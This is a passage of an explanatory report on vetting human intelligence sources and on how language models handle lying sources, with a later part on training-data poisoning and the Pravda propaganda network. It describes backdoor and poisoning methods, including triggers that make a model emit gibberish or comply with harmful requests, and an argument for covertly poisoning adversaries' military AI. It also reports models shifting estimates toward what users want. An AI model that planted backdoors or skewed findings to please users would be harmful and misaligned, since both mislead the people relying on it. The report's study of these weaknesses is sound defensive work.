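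| Method | Liars flagged, out of 100 | Honest sources flagged, out of 900 | Share of flagged sources who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 47 | 351 | 12% |
| Text algorithm, 67% accurate | 67 | 297 | 18% |
| Best video system of 2026, 71% accurate | 71 | 261 | 21% |
| The Council's imaginary polygraph, sensitive setting | 80 | 144 | 36% |
| Yuan and colleagues' system, if 98% held in the field | 98 | 18 | 84% |

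A service could act on the results in the last row. With the 2026 system, it would wrongly suspect nearly four honest sources for every liar it caught, and it would miss 29 liars. That might be good enough for deciding whom to investigate first, as long as officers did not assume that a source who passed was honest.

### Questions, access and track records

Services can also vet a source by testing his claims, for example by asking him questions they can already answer. In an invented example, a genuine source answers each such question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a fabricator, relying on rumour and guesswork, 50 per cent. The chance of five correct answers in a row is then 59 per cent for the genuine source and 3 per cent for the fabricator. If one source in ten is a fabricator, five correct answers reduce the chance that this source is one from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.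 The calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated, so that a fabricator who has read one leaked document cannot answer all five.

The same questions don't expose a double agent whose controllers supply the answers. He might even answer them better than an honest clerk, who forgets things. Each question also gives a fabricator material for his next story.

Another check is whether the source has the access he claims. The clerk who reported the three launchers should work at the defence ministry, in a job that lets him see delivery records. Checking with Curveball's former supervisors would have exposed him. This check works less well against a double agent, who may really have the job he claims.

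A source's track record provides evidence of his honesty, but more slowly than people may expect. A source who lies in a quarter of his reports has about a 6 per cent chance of passing checks on ten randomly chosen reports. In practice the checks are not random, because an intelligence service can most easily verify what it could learn elsewhere, and a double agent's controllers can plan for that.

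### The NATO grades

Services need a short way to pass on the results of vetting to analysts who will never meet the source. NATO armies use a letter for the source and a number for the information, a system that began in British naval intelligence during the Second World War. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives these labels:

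| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtfully true |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

If the clerk has usually been right but nobody can yet confirm the launchers he reported, his report might get a B3. The officer should grade the source (the letter) and the information (the number) separately, since a good source can pass on a false rumour and a known liar can tell the truth. A new source gets an F because nobody knows how reliable he is. Software that converted A to F into the numbers one to six would therefore rank a new source below a known liar.

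Officers have struggled to keep the two judgements apart. Samet describes an earlier US Army field exercise in which fewer than half the reports were graded. Of those that were, 87 per cent had matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 per cent were graded B2. A grade shared by so many reports does little to help an analyst or a program choose between them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course gave grades that differed from the instructors' answers 15 per cent of the time for the source and 49 per cent for the information. A diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions made no difference.

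Samet then tested how officers read the grades by asking 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to turn each grade into a probability that the report was true. The captains repeated the exercise two weeks later. Each captain's answers were fairly consistent between the two sessions, but different captains gave the same grade very different probabilities. About three-quarters of them treated the two scales as closely linked. When the captains judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. In more recent experiments, Canadian and British analysts rated the same items less consistently when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5. A separate grade for the source should be most useful in those cases.

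Samet suggested replacing the pair with one probability that the report is true. That would remove much of the ambiguity but make later corrections harder. If the clerk turned out to be a fabricator, an analyst would need to know how much of a 70 per cent rating came from trust in him.

### Checklists for deception

Analysts also learn checklists for assessing whether an adversary may be deceiving them. An analyst could apply the four standard ones, each known by an acronym, to the clerk's report as follows.

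- **Motive, opportunity and means (MOM):** Would the neighbouring state gain if others believed that it had moved launchers? Does it have a way to plant the story, and can it keep the story up?
- **Past opposition practices (POP):** Has it used false reports or dummy launchers before?
- **Manipulability of sources (MOSES):** Could its security service have found the clerk and taken control of him?
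- **Evaluation of evidence (EVE):** Is his account consistent with itself and with evidence that the state could not have arranged?

Public evidence that these lists improve judgement is very thin. The closest evidence concerns the analysis of competing hypotheses, a related technique in which analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each. Dhami (2019) notes that American and British handbooks for analysts include it despite little research on whether it works. The technique can also break the rules of probability when one explanation is much more likely than the others at the start. Most sources may well be honest, in which case a method that initially treats honesty and deception as equally likely would produce too much suspicion.

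The deception checklists could go wrong in a similar way. A hostile state nearly always has a motive and some means to deceive, so an analyst will often answer yes to the first list whether or not the report is false. In Curveball's case, a checklist about Iraqi deception might have strengthened the analysts' belief that the wall was a trick, when Curveball himself was the deceiver. The third and fourth lists look more useful because they lead the analyst to examine the particular source and evidence that the source could not have shaped.

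### The case for AI in agent validation

Mulligan proposes three uses of AI in validating human agents. Software could analyse a source's face for signs of lying. Small AI-controlled drones could check whether he works where he claims, meets the people he says he meets and lives as he describes. An "AI officer" could handle the first contact with walk-ins, so case officers need not reveal themselves to people who may be dangerous.

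The proposal for facial analysis has the weakest support. *The Digital Case Officer*, by the American policy group Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), also presents micro-expression analysis as a form of machine validation. Its footnote for the claim leads to a page from the company Humint Labs about using language models to chat like a human. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* objects that researchers in this field often take a high accuracy score as proof that faces reveal lies. One of the studies it criticises had four participants. An intelligence service also has no obvious way to build a good training set for agents, because it learns the truth about only some of them, mostly those it has caught lying.

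Following a source with a drone would be more reliable than judging the source's manner, because it checks facts. Human surveillance in a hostile country is expensive and dangerous, and Mulligan argues that drones would be cheaper and easier to deny. A drone could expose a fabricator who never enters the ministry where he claims to work, but it would probably clear a double agent who goes to work there every day. If local security officers traced a drone to the person it was following, they might also find a genuine agent.

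The practical case for using AI is stronger with walk-ins. Mulligan points out that services now have no good way to sort them and that many of the most valuable agents began as walk-ins. Suppose that five in every 100 are valuable and that an AI officer sorts them as accurately as the best video system of 2026. It would turn away one or two of the five and let through about 28 of the other 95. Case officers would face far fewer dangerous meetings, but the service would lose perhaps a quarter or more of the best sources. Mulligan's more modest version, in which the system only helps officers weigh the risk of a meeting, avoids that loss if officers still meet people the system flags as deceptive.

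SCSP warns that opaque models can make it hard to explain why a service targeted someone, or to say who is responsible if an operation fails. It wants an accountable person to make the final decision on recruiting and tasking a source. It can be just as hard to explain why a model rejected a source. If the stated reason is that a clerk was not at work on Monday, an officer can investigate it, but the officer cannot check a deception score of 0.71 that comes without reasons.

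## How does a language model treat a source that is wrong or lying?

Vetting catches only some liars, so retrieval will sometimes give a language model reports from mistaken or dishonest sources along with accurate reports. The model could limit the damage by giving less weight to a report with a visible flaw, or to a source with a poor reputation. In 2026, several research teams tested whether models do either.

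### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, an investment team wanted to know what share of a company's customers stayed. A senior colleague, a bank, another company and an analyst on the team each gave a figure, and the researchers varied the analyst's message. Other versions were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The models came from four families, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and the whole study included more than a million trials.

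In some versions the analyst gave only a figure, and in others he also described a sensible method, with or without supporting statistics. In the most revealing version, the method was sensible but one of the statistics was impossible. For example, the analyst reported that 49 per cent of customers stayed, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03. A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate from a sample is. With 2,400 accounts, it should extend about 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400), or 2 percentage points, on either side of the estimate. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require more than ten million accounts.

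Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index (SPI):

SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (source's value − consensus)

The score measures how far the model's estimate moved from the consensus, which is the average of the other sources' figures, toward the analyst's figure. A score of 0 means that the model followed the consensus, and a score of 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. Weighting all four sources equally would give 0.25. In one trial, the consensus was about 82 per cent and the analyst claimed 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's narrow interval suspicious in its written reasoning, but still estimated 52 to 55 per cent. The midpoint, 53.5, gives a score of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

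The models could find some flaws when that was their only task. Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95 per cent of the time. Five usually caught an implausibly high correlation in the disease example, but none caught the impossible figure in the advertising example more than 23 per cent of the time, since spotting it takes specialist knowledge. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a service that discarded every criticised report would lose the valid ones too.

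Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time it reviewed the message alone. In the four-source chat, its reasoning questioned the interval in only 15 per cent of trials, and it withheld its endorsement of the analyst in about a third of those, or about 5 per cent of all trials. The comparison is imperfect because the first prompt asked for flaws and the second for an estimate, but an intelligence analyst who asks how many launchers are at a depot is also asking for an estimate.

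Even impossible statistics made the analyst more persuasive to the models. Adding them to the description of his method raised his influence about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones did, although a careful reader would give them no credit. Technical language alone was not enough. When the analyst described a method that did not suit the question, his message had hardly more influence than a bare figure.

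Some of the messages also disclosed a conflict of interest, such as that a bank's analyst had priced the company's previous funding round. Disclosure changed the index by only 0.018 on average, while replacing the lone analyst's bare figure with a method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445. A note in an intelligence report that the source wants asylum might have just as little effect. But the disclosures in the experiment were passing remarks, and a plain warning might have a larger effect.

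Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate valid statistics from impossible ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the models processed the message alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when they processed all four sources. The signal needed for the check had either vanished or taken a form the probes could not read. The researchers suspect this is because published statistics are nearly always consistent with the method that produced them, so training gives models few examples of exceptions. They did not test this explanation.

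### Do warnings help?

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions to make the model more careful. The first, a general request to evaluate all sources critically, made no meaningful difference. The second was to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment. The next table shows the checklist's effect on the index when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

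| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

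Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings make models discount all evidence. The two larger Claude models did rely much less on valid evidence after a warning, and the checklist increased the weight that Qwen and OLMo gave to impossible statistics. But the figures also support a slightly more favorable reading, because the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 nearly halved its reliance on the impossible ones while keeping most of its reliance on the valid ones.

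Suppose three reports put about ten launchers at a depot and a fabricator's detailed report claims 40. The average of the four reports is 17.5. With Opus's unwarned score of 0.67, the estimate would be 10 + 0.67 × 30, or about 30 launchers. With the checklist it would be about 18, but the checklist was written with advance knowledge of the flaws. An intelligence service doesn't know what mistake a fabricator will make next, and he may make none that shows in the text.

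### Repeating a weak source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, favour some kinds of source over others. The questions were about invented subjects, such as people, places and products, so the models had no earlier knowledge to draw on. A model received two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between them. The researchers recorded how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources, and they presented every pair in both orders.

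The models were fairly consistent in which sources they preferred. They ranked information from government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of individual people and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Most models also chose an answer rather than "Can't be answered", although nothing in the tables settled the question. A human source is an individual, so a model with these preferences might favor a false government statement over a true report from a well-placed clerk.

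Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users, in three layouts:

| Layout | What the model received | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-table majority** | Two identical tables from two different users, and one conflicting table from the agency | 33.90 points |
| **One-table majority** | One table that named both users as its sources, and one from the agency | 6.17 points |
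| **Repetition** | The same table twice from the same user, and one from the agency | 30.04 points |

When two social media users' tables outnumbered the agency's, every model switched to the social media version. Every model also switched when one user's table appeared twice. Naming both users above a single table had little effect, and the models still preferred the agency. Most of the change therefore came from the repeated text rather than from the addition of a second source.

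This is a serious weakness for a system that retrieves documents from a store, because the same claim can appear in a report, a translation and a paragraph of an assessment. Circular reporting, in which one original claim comes back through several channels, increases the danger. However, the experiment repeated whole tables word for word, and the effect may be weaker for text that overlaps less exactly, such as Curveball's reports, which covered the same topics but were not copies of each other.

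Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the bias but usually did not restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and made a trainable copy of it. The original, or teacher, processed a pair of conflicting tables without repetition. The copy, or student, processed the same pair both with and without a repeated table, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity that training reduced was:

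Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term preserves the model's original preferences between sources, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and individual people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55, or by 79.2 per cent, when an agency's table competed with one that had no source. The student kept 72.5 per cent of the teacher's original preference for the agency. When the agency competed with a social media user, the reduction was 78.3 per cent.

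This is the most encouraging result for any defence in these experiments, though it comes from one small model and one kind of question. Its main limitation for intelligence work is that the student learned to disregard repetition, not to recognise whether two reports have separate origins. Deleting duplicates would also have worked in a tidy experiment, but in a real document store, software that deletes near-identical reports could remove the report of a second witness who happened to see the same thing.

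### Reliable and unreliable sources of the same kind

To choose between two agents, an intelligence service needs a model that can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one of the same kind. A ranking of agencies above individuals does not help with that choice. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in nearly 670,000 trials, using 132 news websites with independent reliability ratings. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, some of them obscure, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named website had given a particular figure, and asked, "What do you think now?" The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the correct one.

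In the study, source discernment meant the rank correlation between how far a model changed its answer and how reliable the website was. A score of 1 would mean that the model always changed its answer more for a more reliable site, and 0 that reliability made no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When two sites made the same claim, a model changed its answer more for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but that was still very little.

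The researchers also measured truth discernment, which is whether a model moves further when the new figure is closer to the truth than its own first answer. Here the models improved with each generation, as three of OpenAI's show:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct first answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
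| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were generally better at judging whether a claim was true, but not whether its source was reliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, but not which websites to trust. The improvement may be of limited use to an intelligence service, because models handled outside information best on subjects where their first answers were already accurate. Services recruit human sources to learn things that no public text contains. A model has little basis for judging, for example, whether three launchers or none arrived at a closed depot on Monday.

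Four instructions helped in different ways:

| Instruction to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step | Better on two measures of truth discernment |
| Rate the source's reliability before answering again | Better source discernment |
| Combine the old answer and the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability | Better source discernment, but the models changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones |
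| First decide whether the original answer was correct | More correct answers kept |

Asking the models to rate each source's reliability raised source discernment to only 0.089. Part of the problem was that their ratings were imprecise, correlating at 0.41 with the independent ratings. The models also applied their own ratings loosely, with a correlation of only 0.46 between those ratings and the changes in their answers. An intelligence service could correct the first problem by supplying its own rating of each source, but the models would still apply the ratings loosely.

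Source discernment did not change significantly when Ashkinaze and colleagues told two models that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search. The test addressed the possible objection that the models were right to be cautious because they had only a user's word for what a website said.

Models can nonetheless make strong judgements about sources when asked. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed seven vision-language models, which process images as well as text, pictures of news articles under different mastheads. In the model they studied most closely, swapping only the outlet's name or logo greatly changed the credibility score, and the outlet carried about 1.8 times as much weight as the evidence in the article. The outlet's identity was relevant, though, because the question was whether this was a credible news source. Schuster and colleagues found that, in 139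 of 195 comparisons, models showed a significantly stronger preference when asked which source was more credible than when choosing between the sources' claims.

A test that asks a model to grade sources may therefore exaggerate how much those grades will affect its summaries. A secret agent also has no public reputation for a model to have learned, so the model would have to rely on what the report says about him, such as a NATO grade of B3. None of these experiments gave the models NATO grades, so they don't show how much a "B" or an "E" would change an answer.

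### Misleading context and leading questions

False reports can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a version of the model Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. In the paper's illustration, the model correctly names a mathematical union's vice-president until other AI agents agree on a different name. Asking a model the same question many times is a common way to check its confidence, but here even complete consistency did not prevent it from being misled. The model was more likely to keep its correct answer if it could also answer related questions. Training based on this finding made newly learned facts about 30 per cent less fragile.

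The person asking the question can bias the answer too. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models data on hospital mergers and asked them to estimate the effect on prices. The researchers had simulated the data, so they knew the correct answer was an average rise of about 4.2 per cent by the end of the period. They kept the data the same and changed the prompt. One prompt said, "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." Another said the user wanted to show that hospitals did raise prices, and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not.

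The models that did best with the neutral prompt tended to shift their estimates in the direction the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The most accurate models often shifted the most. Allen and Peterson argue that a model could present the findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. This is their reply to the fair objection that "I want to show" sounds like a request for advocacy, and that a helpful assistant might make the best case it can.

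An American analyst who expected to find Iraqi weapons in 2002 might have asked a model to show how the reporting supported a weapons programme. If the model had responded as these did, its answer would have favoured his view before he could notice the weaknesses in Curveball's account. An intelligence service can reduce this risk with little effort by asking the model the question in neutral and opposing forms and comparing the answers. If the same evidence leads to different conclusions, the wording has influenced at least one of them.

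### From test questions to intelligence reports

All these experiments used invented or public sources and short tasks, and none involved a classified system. An intelligence service's software may attach source grades, search for contradictions or send doubtful reports to a specialist, and any of these could improve on the results above. It may also have to handle hundreds of long, translated reports, where a flaw is harder to find than in a four-source chat. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

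The three largest experiments also tested no model newer than GPT-5.4, and developers have since released more capable ones. Better reasoning may help newer models catch an impossible interval, but the results from Ashkinaze and colleagues and from Allen and Peterson give us reason not to assume that every weakness shrinks as models improve.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (autumn 2026) examines how AI agents respond when users press them with appeals to authority, citations or persistence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (autumn 2026) studies how source reliability, the independence of evidence and conflicting information affect models' judgements. It warns that people could use such findings to steer a model with selective evidence or misleading descriptions of sources. A double agent's controllers would have an obvious interest in doing this.

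Because a language model can find a flaw in a report without discounting the flawed information, a system could examine each report separately before combining it with others, and attach any specific problem it finds. Pradhan and Goley did not test this change. For a statistic, ordinary software could then do the arithmetic and remove the impossible figure, so the result would not depend on the model taking the flaw into account. An impossible statistic is unusually easy to catch because the text itself shows that it is false. Careful reading cannot show whether the clerk's claim that three launchers arrived on Monday is true, so the service needs evidence about the clerk or the depot from somewhere else.

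## How do false data get into what a model learns?

### From report to training example

A false report can mislead a model even if the model never receives it. Suppose a service wants to train its own classifier to recognise missile launchers. Labelling thousands of photographs by hand is slow, so whenever a human source reports launchers at a site, software labels that week's photographs of the site "launcher". The clerk's invented report then puts a false label on a genuine photograph of a depot full of lorries.

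Training on that label slightly raises the "launcher" score the model gives to similar lorries everywhere. One wrong label among thousands does little harm, but forty from the same source, all wrong in the same way, could do much more.

The report's text can also become training material. A language model that trains on the service's archive learns to predict the clerk's false sentences just as it learns to predict true ones. If an officer graded the report B2, the report may also become a training example for a program that grades sources.

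An analyst who doubts an answer can open the report behind it if the report was a live input, but not if the model learned from it in training. The report's influence then consists of tiny changes to a very large set of numbers, mixed with the changes from every other example. It can also affect answers about depots that the clerk never mentioned.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, and a poisoner can choose examples for their effect on the model. Training data can also become corrupted by accident, as when a source fabricates reports for money or a model learns a drifting sensor's readings as normal. Some writers use "data poisoning" more loosely. An article from CEPA, a policy institute, applies it to AI agents that accept a claim because they keep encountering it, which is a problem with live inputs rather than training data.

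### General damage and hidden triggers

Poisoning can make a model worse overall or make it fail only when a chosen trigger appears. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, describes a common technique for each. Label flipping swaps the labels on training examples so that the model misclassifies things. A backdoor makes the model respond in a particular way to a trigger, such as a phrase or a visual mark, and leaves its behaviour otherwise unchanged.

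Testing is much better at catching general damage than at catching a backdoor. A classifier might normally miss five of the 100 launchers in a set of test photographs. If flipped labels raise that to 30, the developers will notice. A backdoor might instead make the classifier miss every launcher with a certain painted mark. If two of the 100 launchers have the mark, the classifier would miss about seven, and chance often produces a difference that small. If none of them has it, the score does not change.

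Propaganda on the open web doesn't fit either description neatly, because its makers want a model to give wrong answers on selected subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, to anyone who asks.

### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For large models, even 0.1 per cent would be an enormous amount of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

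The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each collection of text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

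Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training. They added the trigger to 300 prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

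With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size. With 100, the attack failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, a share that shrank as the models grew:

| Model size | Standard training text | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| **600 million parameters** | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| **2 billion** | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
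| **7 billion** | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| **13 billion** | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

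These numbers are small enough to worry an intelligence service. Curveball alone supplied about 100 reports, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. But the counts do not carry over directly to intelligence reports, because the poisoned documents in such experiments all teach the same link between a trigger and a response, whereas Curveball's reports were meant for human readers and covered many subjects.

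The study has other limits. Its largest model is about a thirtieth the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024. Gibberish is simple to learn, and nobody yet knows whether a subtler behaviour, such as understating one country's troop numbers, would take more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial developers add. They call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive and say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

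### The Pravda network and chatbot answers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models in this way is by Pravda, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33 per cent of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48 per cent of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

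In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower rate. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots and attributed most of the problem to data voids, subjects with so few good pages that searches turn up bad ones. Two studies in 2026 again found higher rates. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, used only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

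| Study | Answers | Main result | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Ten chatbots | 33% repeated the false claim | Finished chatbots; the audit speaks of "retrieved data" |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda | Chatbots connected to search |
| Demos, in InternetUA | 3,000 from five models | About one in six supported or strengthened the claim | Finished models; Demos stresses planted web pages |
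| GDI | 128 each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated the claim | Models that searched the web |

The studies did not all count the same thing. GDI's 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent and Claude in 28 per cent, or about 34 and 20 per cent of all their answers. The choice of questions also matters. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for not publishing the full set. But intelligence analysts ask obscure questions as part of their job, so a rate from subjects with almost no coverage may be closer to their experience than a rate from famous, widely debunked stories.

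None of the four studies isolates what a model learned in training. That would require switching search off and asking about claims that appeared before the model's training ended. Most of the evidence points to retrieval. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow prompts that closely matched its articles. Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, so about eight of the 34 answers would have come from the broad prompts if the type of prompt had made no difference. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude named the Russian state media reports it had found from July 2026 and said it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

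A data void does not rule out Russian manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially, and the Pravda network, which publishes millions of articles, is well placed to fill one. Their evidence counts against the idea that Pravda has changed models' answers generally, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that Pravda targets data voids.

Chatbots also seem to handle well-covered falsehoods better than the search engines they are replacing. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

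### What is already in the training data

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training more directly in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000, equal to 0.002 per cent of the roughly two billion pages in one monthly release. The articles share no trigger and teach no single response, so their number cannot be compared directly with the 250 documents in the laboratory study.

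The researchers then tested what Llama 3.1 405B had memorised by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The model did the same with a Chinese state broadcaster's press release. The researchers could not test Pravda properly because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

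A page's presence in the archive does not mean that a model will learn its text or repeat its claims. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text because the crawler does not run the scripts that load it. A model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence may still reject the article's claim when asked about it.

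Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion piece from July 2026, overstates what these studies show. It describes Pravda, Glassbridge and RT material in Common Crawl, then says that a major model "reproduced this content nearly verbatim". Readers would naturally take that to include Pravda, but the political texts that DFRLab recovered were the RT article and the press release. The piece also credits the UK AI Security Institute with evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models, but the institute's researchers had deliberately poisoned their own models with gibberish. The author concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

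His recommendation that defence agencies find out what their models trained on is still sensible, since filtering is easiest before training starts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a European language model removed Pravda's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, from its training data. They knew of no earlier model whose builders had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. But blocking a list of sites will not catch claims that other sites have copied. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* found the network's content on Wikipedia, which many language models learn from.

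### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Public propaganda reaches any model whose training data happen to include it. A military might prefer to corrupt one opponent's system, and Bresnick and Probasco see the spread of AI decision support as an opportunity to do so. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Conti argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, so that a drone's software might, for example, mistake American vehicles for something else. Under the law he relies on, such an operation would need a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress.

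Conti thinks that the most effective way to get false data into a model's training is through people. An engineer who secretly works for the other side, or an agent with access to a laboratory or a contractor, could alter data that no outsider can reach. Unlike Curveball, such a person need not persuade anyone of anything if he can change the files. Conti writes that the idea "is not hypothetical", but he cites no actual poisoning operation. His support for the claim is that China produces much of the world's AI talent and that most Chinese doctoral students in the field stay in America.

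He also revises his own claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification", writing instead that it might make misidentification statistically more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys. He expects China and Russia to check their datasets, and warns that American systems are exposed too because they rely on open, commercial and foreign data. An opponent might also keep using a damaged system, kill civilians with it and blame Washington.

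An intelligence service that poisons a foreign military's training data may also never learn whether the developers filtered out its examples or whether later training erased their effect. In the Second World War, by contrast, British codebreakers could see which of the double agents' lies the Germans believed. The lack of such feedback makes careful deception harder, but it would not stop a government that only wanted to make its opponents distrust their own machines.

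### Withdrawing a report that a model has learned

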